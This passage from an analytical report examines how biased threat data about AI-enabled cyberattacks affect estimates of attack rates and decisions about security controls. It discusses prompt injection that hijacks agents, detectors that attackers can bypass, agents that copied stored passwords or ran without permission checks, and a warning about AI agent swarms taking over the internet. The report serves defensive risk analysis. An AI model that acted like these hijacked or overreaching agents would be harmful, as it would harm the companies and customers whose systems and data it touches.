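Evidence from other countries supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Martin (2026) reports in *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator* that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office recorded 1,371 cyber incidents between July and September, more than in any earlier quarter. Only September falls within the period the NCSC described. *Cyber security incidents hit highest level in two years* (NCSC NZ, 2026) describes the same quarter as the New Zealand agency's busiest in two years.

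The British data allow a check that nobody seems to have carried out. Companies also report accidents to the regulator, such as emails sent to the wrong person, and attackers' use of AI shouldn't affect those. The total for all incidents also reached a record, 4,604, of which 1,371 were cyber incidents and 3,233 were not. If an earlier quarter had 1,000 cyber incidents and 3,000 others (both invented), cyber incidents would have risen by 37% and the others by 8%, probably because companies had become more willing to report. Adjusting the cyber figure for that 8% (1.37 ÷ 1.08) would leave a rise of 27% to be explained by attacks and their detection. If accidents had risen as fast as cyber incidents, there would be little reason to believe that attacks had increased.

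According to EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026), the incident-response company Sygnia recorded three times as many attacks in October 2026 as in October 2025, while some other companies remained near the previous year's level. The companies' results could differ because they have different customers or because some lack staff. On 29 October alone, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first six months of the year. A company already working at capacity can't take on more cases even if attacks double, so its casework will show no increase. Threat reports based on casework from this period may therefore understate the increase in attacks, and they will probably overrepresent victims important enough to get help. Requests for help would be a better measure than completed investigations.

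Two other sources show no increase, but their data end too early to contradict the others. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares polls that the research group Epoch AI ran with Ipsos in June and September and finds no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. The polls cover individuals, so they could miss a rise in attacks on companies that few adults noticed. Stevenson's *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (2026) cites a count by the nonprofit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse of 1,969 US breaches in the first half of 2026, about 10% fewer than a year earlier.

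The number of people affected is a much worse measure than the number of breaches. The same nonprofit recorded 343 million exposures in that half-year, nearly 80% of them from a single attack on the education platform Canvas. The Canvas figure of 275 million people came from the attackers, while public filings confirmed about 18,400. Japan's total of 260 million people is also unreliable, because it is more than twice the country's population and counts many people several times.

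*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that at the beginning of November, when the NCSC's chief executive warned of an "unprecedented rise" to come, experts had not yet observed an increase in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. Three weeks later, the agency described a rise that had begun in September. The NCSC's two statements can both be true because the later one concerned attacks on vulnerabilities that were already known.

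The agency also observed that the frameworks are noisy and easy to detect. This helps defenders, but it distorts estimates based on the number of reports. Suppose that human hackers carry out 1,000 attacks each month and that 10% of their attacks lead to a report, compared with 40% of attacks by AI frameworks. If frameworks took over half of the attacks, reports would rise from 100 to 250 a month with no increase in attacks. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier. If they are, reports could fall while attacks continued at the same rate.

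Attacks on companies very probably increased in October 2026, at least in Japan, and AI frameworks probably contributed. The available counts aren't enough to estimate a worldwide growth rate or AI's share. They also provide almost no evidence about attacks on AI agents, because none includes a separate figure for them.

### When last year's rate no longer applies

A company needs to know how often attacks will happen while its agent is in use, but even a perfect count covers only past attacks. Past rates can go out of date quickly because AI models can improve a great deal within a few months. In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance said of AI's effect on hacking that "the timeline is not years, it is months". On 1 December, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had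 just solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

Official statistics are slower. DSIT began its latest interviews in August 2025 and asked about the previous 12 months, so the oldest incidents in the survey date from August 2024. By December 2026, those incidents were more than two years old, and the newest were about a year old.

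If attacks kept doubling every three months, the current rate would be about three times the past year's average, and a company that used that average to forecast the next year would underestimate attacks by a factor of 16. Nobody has shown that attacks on AI systems are growing this fast, and such growth would have to slow eventually.

The rate of successful attacks can also change while the number of attempts stays the same. CSIS cites a Microsoft finding that people are 4.5 times as likely to click on phishing emails written by AI as on traditional ones. If the share of phishing emails written by AI rose from 10% to 50%, the same number of emails would get about double the clicks (2.75 / 1.35 = 2.04).

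Attackers also respond to defences. If an input filter stops 90% of today's hostile emails, attackers have a reason to find new wording, and their success rate next year may be higher than the test result. Rates can also fall, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate every recent rise. Microsoft's repair of the EchoLeak flaw ended that particular attack, and ransomware became less common among UK businesses in DSIT's survey.

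A shorter period makes an estimate more current but less precise. For a count of c independent incidents, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 / √c of the count. If an organisation observes 10 incidents a month, a year's total of 120 has a margin of 18%, while a single month has a margin of 62%. Three months, with 30 incidents and a margin of 36%, may be a reasonable compromise. The organisation can also compare the yearly and quarterly rates. If the quarterly rate is higher by much more than its margin, the yearly average is out of date.

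Some data, such as the count of exposed ARTEX servers, may show a change before victims report any harm. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reports that Censys found 1,465 machines with exposed copies of the framework. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* adds that at least a tenth ran alongside other malicious tools. The others may belong to criminals, legitimate testers or curious people, and the scan misses careful attackers, who don't leave their servers exposed. One scan can't show growth, but Censys could repeat it every week. A steep rise would be a warning even if nobody knew who owned the machines.

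Another possible leading indicator is CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. According to a Newsweek analysis reported by Stevenson, CISA had added 246 entries in 2026 by 30 September, compared with 245 in all of 2025. At that pace the year would end with 328, an increase of 34%. Each exploited flaw adds one entry, whether it was attacked once or 10,000 times. The catalogue also grew while the count of US breaches fell in the first half of the year. A leading indicator is useful only if its past changes were followed by changes in actual harm, and most indicators for AI attacks are too new to check.

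*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes decoys that specifically attract AI agents and get them to reveal their goals. Researchers could leave the same decoys in place for years, which could provide a steadier indicator of how often attacks happen. However, attackers might learn to recognise the decoys, so a fall in recorded attempts might not mean fewer attacks.

A range conveys this uncertainty better than a single number. Suppose researchers know of three hijacked refund agents among 2,000 companies over six months. The observed rate is 3 / (2,000 × 0.5) = 0.3% per company per year. If between 5% and 20% of hijackings become known, the true rate is between 1.5% and 6%. If the rate could stay level or as much as quadruple over the next year, the forecast runs from 1.5% to 24%. Chance variation in a count of three would widen it further. The calculation also shows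 which unknown matters most. Here, the share of hijackings that become known and future growth each contribute a factor of four, so learning more about either would narrow the range equally.

### Reporting duties and shared data

Estimates will improve only if more companies report attacks in a consistent form. The main US effort to achieve this is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Once its final rule takes effect, covered organisations will have to report qualifying incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule, which went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Many companies had asked for a narrower scope. Until the rule takes effect,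 only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form on 9 November. The form covers malware, social engineering, hacking and insiders, and describes attackers' actions using MITRE ATT&CK, which has no ID for an AI that runs a whole attack. Adding a specific question about AI would help only if the form also had a field for the evidence behind the answer.

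In the EU, the NIS2 directive of 2022 requires organisations in important sectors to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. National authorities pass anonymised totals to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, every three months. The final report is valuable because companies know little in the first few days. In Japan's data for early October, for example, the number of people affected was still unknown in 24% of cases. A hijacked agent that paid out a few small refunds would hardly count as a significant incident, so reports under these rules will omit most minor attacks on AI systems.

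New reporting requirements will also create false trends. If 15% of covered organisations report attacks voluntarily and 60% do so once the law requires it, the number of reports will quadruple even if attacks stay level. Analysts should treat the first year under a new rule as the start of a new series and compare later years with it.

Companies can also share data voluntarily. Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reports that associations of US infrastructure operators asked Congress in November 2026 to renew the 2015 information-sharing law for another ten years. The law protects companies from some legal risks when they share threat data, which can make them more willing to share. But it doesn't require them to, so the shared cases remain a convenience sample.

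*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* goes further and proposes that governments set up an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange. AI companies, cloud platforms and others who run the infrastructure that agents use would pool their signals about attacks by AI agents. The exchange would operate in the public interest and resemble the existing Global Signal Exchange. It could count an attacker only once, even if they used several companies' models. It could also compare members' lists of cases in confidence to estimate how many cases all of them had missed.

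However, sharing can undermine that estimate. If one member tells the others what to look for, they will find the same attackers, the overlap between their lists will grow and the estimated total will shrink, even though the number of attacks hasn't changed. The exchange could avoid this by recording which members found each case on their own before anyone shared it. It would also need denominators, such as the number of accounts or agent sessions each member examined. Members would contribute most by regularly reviewing randomly chosen sessions, because even a review that found no attacks would put an upper limit on how common they are.

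## Choosing and tuning controls with biased evidence

A company can often choose a control without knowing exactly how often attacks happen. It only needs to know whether they happen often enough for the control to save more money than it costs, and it can sometimes learn that even from a heavily biased report.

### The break-even rate

A control's expected yearly saving is

attempts per year × chance of success × loss per success × share of successes prevented.

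The control pays if this saving exceeds its yearly cost, which means that

attempts per year > cost / (chance of success × loss × share of successes prevented).

Suppose the refund company's input filter costs $50,000 a year. Without it, 10% of injection attempts would succeed, and each success would cost $2 million. The filter would prevent half of those successes, so it breaks even at 50,000 / (0.10 × 2,000,000 × 0.50) = 0.5 attempts a year, or one every two years. The table compares the company's three options against the same attack, again with invented numbers.

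| Control | Yearly cost | Share of successes prevented | Break-even attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter permissions | $20,000 | 95% | 0.1 |
| Input filter | $50,000 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Monitoring | $150,000 | 30% | 2.5 |

Suppose a threat report implies two attempts a year, but the team thinks that figure could be up to ten times too high. The true rate is then between 0.2 and 2 attempts a year. Throughout that range, tighter permissions save more than they cost and monitoring costs more than it saves, so the report's bias doesn't affect either decision. Only the decision about the filter depends on where in the range the true rate lies.

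In the same example, if 0.2 and 2 attempts a year are equally likely, knowing the true rate would be worth $15,000 for a one-year decision. The filter would lose $30,000 a year at the lower rate and gain $150,000 at the higher one, so buying it without knowing the rate gains $60,000 on average. A team that knew the rate would buy only at the higher one and gain $75,000 on average. A leading threat-intelligence subscription costs $100,000 or more, far more than it could save on this decision.

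The controls also affect each other. Once tighter permissions prevent 95% of successful attempts, the filter can only halve the remaining 5%, and its break-even rate rises from 0.5 to 10 attempts a year. A company that evaluates each control separately may buy both when it needs only one.

The cost should include disruption. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of 10,000 legitimate emails a day and each mistake takes $5 of staff time to fix, this adds $18,250 a year and raises the break-even rate to about 0.7. A false-positive rate of 2% adds $365,000 and raises it to about 4. Not knowing which of these rates a vendor means by "low" could therefore create more uncertainty than the bias in the attack counts.

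### When frequency matters little

Some controls are worth their cost at almost any plausible attack rate. If the loss in the filter example were $200 million, the break-even rate would be one attempt every 200 years. The formula also undervalues protection against a loss that would bankrupt the company, because a bankrupt company can't recover the loss through later savings. Very cheap controls can also be worthwhile when attacks are rare. If removing an unused tool from an agent costs $100 and prevents half of the successful attacks, which cost $2 million each, it breaks even at one attempt every 1,000 years.

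The frequency of past attacks also matters less when any attacker can exploit a weakness built into the system, because attempts can multiply quickly. Prompt injection is such a weakness, because an agent takes in strangers' text along with its owner's instructions. In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*, Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) write that, to their knowledge, attackers can bypass all current detection systems under some conditions. They work for Cisco, which runs such a system.

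This favours controls that limit what a hijacked agent can do over controls that try to recognise every hostile email. In Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026), Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, recommends constraining agents' permissions and monitoring their activity. He grants that such controls mean giving up some capability and speed. Defenders still have to weigh those losses, so a structural weakness doesn't justify every control proposed to address it.

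### Claims that nobody can refute

If a buyer sets aside how often attacks happen, the break-even formula justifies any control once the assumed loss is large enough, and a year without attacks doesn't prove the buyer wrong. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that much security advice has this defect.

Herley's argument starts from the fact that nobody can observe that a system is secure. A system that has survived for ten years may just not have failed yet. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that some measure is necessary for security, because a critic would have to show that a system is secure without it. Herley had used a six-character, lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't refute the advice to use longer passwords, because someone could still guess his password tomorrow.

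The claim that a measure is sufficient is different, since one successful attack refutes it. New evidence can therefore show that defenders need to do more, but never that they can stop doing something. Herley describes the result as a ratchet that only moves upward. For example, giving every account its own password is sufficient to keep a breach at one site from affecting the others. Treating it as necessary means that a person with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords must memorise 4,525 random bits, the equivalent of 1,362 digits of pi. (The passwords take up 4,000 bits, and remembering which one belongs to which account takes up the rest.)

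Weaker claims have a similar problem. Suppose someone says only that a measure improves security, and people who use it turn out to suffer as many attacks as people who don't. Its supporters can answer that it is a backup that helps only when other defenses fail, that attackers haven't yet tried the route it blocks, or that the attack is too rare for the study to detect a difference. Herley accepts that each answer can be correct, but if these answers are always available, no result counts against the measure.

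His remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. "An agent without an input filter isn't secure" states no such conditions. An experiment could, however, disprove the claim that "of 1,000 hostile emails written by people who know about the filter, at most half as many will succeed with it as without it." The case for tighter permissions is also testable, because a single unauthorised refund by a restricted agent would refute it.

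*Guarantees in Security* (2024) suggests that claims about security should evolve through counterexamples, as scientific theories and mathematical theorems do. EchoLeak was such a counterexample for Microsoft's injection classifier. This process improves claims that a defence is sufficient, but it doesn't reverse Herley's ratchet, because a counterexample to one defence is usually a reason to add another.

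Warnings about attackers can be unfalsifiable too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents could build a network of hijacked machines able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, the former head of the NCSC, replied that this "is not a credible warning". According to Johnson, Martin objected that it doesn't explain how the network would spread, survive or escape the police. The deadline makes the warning more testable than most, but a year without such a takeover wouldn't refute it, because it is only about what could happen. Defenders could test each step if the mechanism were explained, though the lack of an explanation doesn't show that the danger is unreal.

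The break-even rule partly answers Herley, because it makes the buyer commit to a specific attempt rate. The filter is worth its price only if the company faces more than 0.5 attempts a year. If similar companies would notice every attempt and record none in six company-years, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/6 = 0.5 a year. Twelve companies could collect that much evidence in six months. A company that writes down such a condition when it buys a control has a reason to cancel the contract if evidence later shows the condition isn't met.

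### Detecting rare attacks

Filters and monitoring both rely on detectors, and the usefulness of a detector's alarms depends on the base rate. Let b be the share of sessions that are malicious, d the share of malicious sessions the detector catches, and f its false-positive rate. Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

Suppose a detector catches 99% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A vendor tests it on a set in which half the sessions are malicious. A company then uses it on real traffic, where 1 in 10,000 sessions is malicious.

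| | Test set | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions | 5,000 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 5,000 | 999,900 |
| Real attacks flagged | 4,950 | 99 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 50 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 99% | 1% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but real traffic contains so many harmless sessions that 1% of them far outnumber the attacks. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces the effect with a medical test that has the same numbers. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and the test for it is 99% accurate, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

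Axelsson then applied the formula to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The base rate is 20 in a million. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false-positive rate, that share falls only to 58%. The false-positive rate has a much larger effect, and Axelsson calls it the limiting factor. It has to be roughly as low as the base rate for at least half of the alarms to be real.

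Axelsson had no experimental data on how many false alarms security staff tolerate. Studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators would already have lost faith in a system if half of its alarms were false. He also cites old advice to burglars to break in during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

A biased threat report can lead a company to buy a detector that its staff will end up ignoring. If the report suggests that one session in 100 is malicious, the detector in the table should have a precision of 50%. If the true rate is one in 10,000, staff will investigate about 100 false alarms for every attack they find.

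Low precision can still be acceptable when attacks are expensive. An investigation is worthwhile if

precision × loss avoided > cost of the investigation.

At a precision of 1% and a cost of $10 per alarm, investigating every alarm is worthwhile only if catching a real attack avoids a loss of more than $1,000. The refund company should investigate alarms about the theft of customer records, but could let $50 refunds go through and check a sample of them afterwards.

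Running a second detector on only the flagged sessions can also help. Suppose it catches 90% of the attacks among them and has a false-positive rate of 1%. It would keep 89 of the 99 attacks and about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, raising precision to 47%. This assumes that the two detectors make independent mistakes. If both flag angry customers' emails for containing the word "ignore", for example, the gain will be much smaller.

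Many security teams can't keep up with their alerts. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, writes that companies face upwards of 3,000 alerts a day and that nearly half go uninvestigated in many organisations. In a survey in Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), 40% of respondents had turned off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the resources to investigate its alerts. When a team turns off a rule, the attacks it would have caught are also missing from the team's statistics.

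### Where the 94.1% figure comes from

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) describes about 16.9 million alerts from systems belonging to customers of the security company Intezer. About 73,000 of them (0.43%) were related to AI. Intezer classified 94.1% of these as noise (about 68,700 false alarms), 5.8% as genuine risks without a compromise (about 4,200), and 0.02% as real attacks (about 15).

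Most of the 73,000 alerts were about employees' own AI tools. Coding agents open command shells, read stored credentials and download software, much as an intruder would, and older detection rules can't distinguish the two. The genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop program set off a "ransomware" alarm at several customers. More than half of the alerts with a "critical" verdict came from one rule at one customer, where a coding agent was setting up an ordinary work environment.

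The figure therefore doesn't measure attacks on AI systems or attackers' use of AI. Intezer found no confirmed attack in which a customer's own agent caused a compromise. The real attacks it describes were phishing emails that imitated AI brands, such as a fake invitation to advertise on Google's Gemini. The 0.02% combines these emails with alarms set off by coding agents, though the two hardly belong in the same population.

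The 94.1% isn't a false-positive rate either, because it is a share of alerts, not of harmless events. If the agents had performed 100 million harmless actions, 68,700 false alarms would mean a false-positive rate of only 0.07%. The figure also excludes attacks that set off no alarm.

Intezer's automated system passed only 5.4% of the AI-related alerts, about 3,900, to human analysts. Even if these included all 15 attacks, analysts would have had to read about 260 alerts for each attack. They also can't have seen all of the genuine risks, which made up 5.8% of the alerts, though the system may have marked the others for follow-up.

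These risks may matter more than the 15 attacks. The main one was agents running with a setting that lets them act without asking permission. In another case, an agent copied every password stored on a Mac into a temporary file because it needed one of them. A company can fix both problems without knowing how often attackers exploit them.

The growth figures are less reliable. Fishbein reports a 685% rise (nearly eightfold) from February to June 2026, and later an 18-fold rise in six months. Intezer's reporting was stable across regions only from February to June, so the larger figure probably includes months with less complete data. The article also applies the 685% to AI's share of all alerts in one place and to the number of AI-related alerts in another. The two would match only if the total number of alerts had stayed level, but Intezer was adding customers at the time.

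The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reprinted the article in September, so the 94.1% there is not a second measurement. Intezer sells automated alert sorting and benefits if readers believe people waste time on false alerts. But the finding fits the formula's prediction for rare attacks, and the examples make the explanation credible.

Fishbein recommends adjusting the noisiest rules and running agents in isolated environments with restricted access. Isolation is safer because it limits the damage an agent can do and makes its actions easier to distinguish from its user's. A rule that exempts coding agents would also exempt hijacked ones, such as the assistants that stole passwords in the SANDWORM_MODE campaign.

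### When reports train the detectors

Threat reports also influence what detectors look for, and the detectors then supply the cases for the next report. Suppose attackers make 500 type A attacks and 500 type B attacks every year. A company's detectors catch 20% of A and 10% of B, so its first report contains 100 cases of A and 50 of B. Since A looks like the bigger problem, the company spends its whole budget on detecting A and doubles that detection rate each year.

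| Report | A detected | B detected | Cases of A | Cases of B | Reported share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 10% | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Second | 40% | 10% | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| Third | 80% | 10% | 400 | 50 | 89% |

Type A made up half of the attacks throughout. The company's protection did improve, from catching 150 attacks to catching 450. But each report seems to confirm the choice that the previous one suggested, and type B gets no attention.

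Anthropic uses its misuse study to tune its detectors. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic has updated Claude's classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors and is expanding them to catch techniques associated with high risk scores. This is sensible, but the next set of banned accounts will probably contain more high-scoring actors even if attackers behave exactly as before. Anthropic has also begun to block some requests immediately on its most capable models, including requests for help with ransomware. This could change what attackers ask for or drive them elsewhere. The company is also widening its search somewhat by developing signals for autonomous attacks that don't fit ATT&CK.

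Swanda and colleagues describe a more automated loop at Cisco. Every night, software collects research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports about attacks on language models. It gives each item a priority score from 0 to 5:

priority = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3.

T is the priority of the attack technique, M is the priority of the affected model, S is the credibility of the source, and E is the ease of implementation. Analysts review items above a threshold, and the software archives the rest. The team uses the selected reports to write detection rules and to generate artificial attacks for training its classifiers.

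An item about a technique that isn't on Cisco's priority list gets the lowest value for T. If M, S and E are all 4, an item with a T of 5 scores 4.3. If the lowest value is 0, an item about an unlisted technique scores 2.7 and may end up in the archive. E also depends on whether analysts could write a simple detection rule for the attack and whether example data exist. The score therefore favours attacks that are already known and easy to detect. This helps Cisco respond quickly, but it may learn little about unfamiliar attacks.

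Swanda and colleagues call their system a "self-reinforcing improvement cycle", which describes both its strength and its weakness. Analysts can correct it by adding sources by hand, updating the priorities regularly and reviewing what the detectors caught and missed. A review of misses will reveal unknown attacks only if someone also looks at activity that no detector flagged and no customer reported.

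Random audits of unflagged sessions can estimate how many attacks a detector misses. Suppose a detector that caught 99% of attacks in testing finds 99 attacks in a million live sessions and leaves about 990,000 sessions unflagged. Experts read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions and find two attacks. The estimated number of missed attacks is 990,000 × 2 / 10,000 = 198, so the detector caught about a third of all attacks. With only two cases, the 95% range runs from about 24 to 715 missed attacks. Even at the low end, the detector would have missed about 20% of attacks, compared with 1% in testing.

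An audit can sample the riskiest sessions more heavily without biasing its estimate of total attacks, provided the company knows each session's chance of selection. An attack found among sessions sampled at a rate of 1 in 20 counts as 20 attacks, and one found at a rate of 1 in 1,000 counts as 1,000. If auditors find three attacks at the first rate and one at the second, the estimated total is 3 × 20 + 1,000 = 1,060. Because a single attack found in the low-risk group adds 1,000 to the estimate, that group also needs a reasonable sample.

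Auditors can miss the same attacks the detector misses, so the company should hide some known attacks in the sample to see how many the auditors recognise. Reading ordinary customers' sessions also intrudes on their privacy, and removing names reduces the intrusion but doesn't eliminate it.

To measure trends, a company could also keep last year's detector and run it on this year's traffic. Any increase in its alarms wouldn't be due to a better detector, though attackers may have learned to avoid the old one. Cisco's platform can run several versions of a detector side by side to test new releases, so the extra work should be modest.

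### How reports enter standards and risk models

Standards recommend lists of controls based on threat reports, but readers seldom see how weak the underlying data were. In *An Evidence Quality Assessment Model for Cybersecurity Policymaking*, Hussain, Shaikh and colleagues point out that policy advisers have to assess mixed sources, often quickly and sometimes with little relevant expertise, and propose a model for assessing the quality of the evidence.

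An appendix to Verizon's DBIR, by Tony Martin-Vegue, explains how to use weak data. He tells readers to start with the figures for organisations of their industry, size and region, then adjust them up or down. He treats an organisation's own history of attacks as the strongest evidence for an adjustment. Next in his list are the results of tests by outside experts, the organisation's controls and its ability to detect problems. He gives less weight to insurers' questionnaires and conversations with similar organisations. In his example, a hospital has been phished twice in eighteen months and doesn't require a second proof of identity for remote access, so it raises its estimate of phishing risk.

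This is good advice, but it includes no rule for how much to adjust. The starting figure is also a share of breaches, so the hospital first has to multiply it by the yearly chance of a breach, as with the DBIR's ransomware figure. If that chance is 2% and 14% of breaches involve phishing, the yearly chance of a breach involving phishing is 0.28%. A hospital that considers itself twice as vulnerable as the others would use 0.56% in the break-even formula.

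The CIS Controls, a widely used set of safeguards, are more closely tied to the DBIR. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) matches that report's findings to particular controls. For example, the rise of software vulnerabilities supports keeping an inventory of software and fixing its flaws, and ransomware supports keeping recoverable copies of data. The Center concludes that basic practices "still provide the most effective defense".

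The DBIR can't support that conclusion, because it reports how organisations were breached, not how often each control prevented a breach. The Center also doesn't mention sampling bias or margins of error. It has contributed data to the DBIR for 13 years, and the DBIR recommends its controls, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The controls are mostly sensible, and other evidence supports some of them.

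OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, lists the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The list helps a team check whether it has overlooked something, but a risk's rank isn't an attack rate, so it can't go into the break-even formula. The list can also become part of a feedback loop, because Swanda and colleagues used it, along with MITRE ATLAS and a NIST taxonomy, to build the categories that guide Cisco's collection of reports. Herley used OWASP's earlier password advice as one of his examples. He notes that OWASP called its recommendations "best practices", and argues that such a label makes no claim that evidence could test.

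*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) aims to help AI companies and governments decide when a model's contribution to cyberattacks becomes intolerable. It finds that companies' existing thresholds mostly describe what a model can do and have little connection to evidence of harm. To account for uncertainty, it proposes using Bayesian networks rather than a single new threshold. These are diagrams of linked events, with a probability for each event given the ones that lead to it. Analysts can use them to combine test results, incident data and expert judgement, and update the result when new evidence arrives.

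A small network for phishing might have three events: an attacker uses AI to write the email, the victim clicks, and the attacker gets into the account. Suppose half of all phishing emails are written with AI, people click on 10% of those and 4% of the others, and 20% of clicks lead to a stolen account. Then 7% of emails get a click and 1.4% lead to a stolen account. Varying AI's share of the emails from 20% to 80% moves that last figure only from 1.0% to 1.8%, while varying the chance that a click leads to a stolen account from 5% to 40% moves it from 0.35% to 2.8%. An analyst should therefore investigate account protection before trying to find out how many phishing emails AI wrote.

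The network can show where data are weak, but it can't correct them. Jackson and colleagues open their paper with cases from Anthropic's misuse reports, including GTG-1002. If an analyst used that campaign to estimate both how often attackers use autonomous agents and how often those agents succeed, one selected case would distort two probabilities in the network. Each probability needs a range that allows for selection bias as well as chance.

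### Evidence on whether controls work

The break-even formula also needs the share of successful attacks that a control prevents, which threat reports rarely measure. The best overview is *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024). It reviews 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from universities, that compared real organisations' security measures with what later happened to those organisations. Woods and Seymour both work for the cyber insurer Coalition, whose data are among those reviewed, and Woods is also at the University of Edinburgh.

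Reducing the attack surface (the number of ways into a system) was consistently the most effective measure. In a study by the insurance broker Marsh, organisations that hardened their systems by removing or locking down unneeded features were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim, compared with 2.92 times for the next-best measure. Fixing known flaws quickly came second across the studies. Coalition found that customers with one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim, and those with software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely.

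The results for multi-factor authentication seem to conflict. A Microsoft study found that it reduced the risk of an account being compromised by 99%, while in Marsh's data it was the least effective of eleven controls. Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations apply it inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers.

Inconsistent use could explain a large part of the gap. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, each with a 1% chance of being compromised in a year. At least one compromise is almost certain. If the company protects 950 accounts and cuts their risk by 99%, the expected number of compromised accounts falls from 10 to about 0.6, a reduction of 94%. But the chance of at least one compromise is still 45%, mostly because of the 50 unprotected accounts. The control would therefore look much more effective in a study that counts compromised accounts than in one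 that counts companies with at least one compromised account.

This evidence doesn't prove that the controls caused the differences, because careful organisations tend to do many things well. Suppose that careful organisations make claims at a rate of 1% a year and careless ones at 4%, and that some control has no effect. If 80% of the organisations with the control are careful, compared with 20% of those without it, the claim rates will be 1.6% and 3.4%, and the control will seem to cut claims by about half. One study in the review may show this problem. Ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication were less likely to pay the ransom (69% compared with 81%), although a login check doesn't help anyone restore encrypted data.

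The ranking may also favour controls that researchers can measure. Most of the studies scanned organisations' networks from outside, which reveals exposed services and outdated software but not staff training or internal permissions. This can't fully explain the ranking, because hardening also came first among the eleven controls that Marsh compared.

Woods and Seymour conclude that how well an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. They therefore doubt that laws requiring specific controls would reduce risk much. They also reject tests on imaginary companies as a substitute for field data. In one such test, the UK's Cyber Essentials controls at least partly mitigated 98.5% of the vulnerabilities that affected four imaginary companies. But the test relied on the assumption that the companies installed updates promptly, and the vulnerabilities were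 a random sample, while real attackers pick the most useful ones.

The review collected its industry studies in 2023, so it contains little or nothing about AI agents. Removing tools and permissions that an agent doesn't need also reduces the attack surface, and very likely helps. But nobody can apply the factor of 5.58 from Marsh's data to agents. Taken at face value, that factor means the control prevents 82% of claims (1 − 1/5.58). If half of the effect came from careful companies being careful in other ways, the figure would be 41%, and the break-even rate would double. Estimates of attack rates are often uncertain by a factor of ten or more, so a rough figure for effectiveness may be good enough.

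A company can also measure the filter's effectiveness itself. Testers who know how the filter works send hostile emails to two copies of the company's agent, one with the filter and one without. If 5% of the attacks succeed with the filter and 10% without it, sending 200 emails to each copy would give a margin of error of about 5 points for the difference, so the test could barely detect it. With 1,000 emails to each, the margin would be 2.3 points.

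### Matching claims to decisions

Even when a threat report's data are biased, its claims can justify some decisions. The table covers four types of claim: that an attack is possible, that it is common, that it is growing, and that a control stops it. For each type, the table lists examples of decisions the claim can justify and the decisions that need other evidence.

| Claim | Decisions it can support | Decisions that need more evidence |
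|---|---|---|
| The attack is possible | Test one's own system for the flaw, make cheap fixes, and limit what a hijacked agent could do | Hiring staff to watch for the attack, or buying an expensive filter |
| The attack is common | Buy a control if its break-even rate is below the whole plausible range of attack rates, and reject it if it is above | Buying a control whose break-even rate is within the range, or predicting a detector's precision |
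| The attack is growing | Review the decision sooner, prefer short contracts, and start counting attempts | Extending the growth rate into next year's budget |
| The control stops the attack | Shortlist products that did well against testers who could adapt | Predicting how much money the control will save, or dropping another control because of it |
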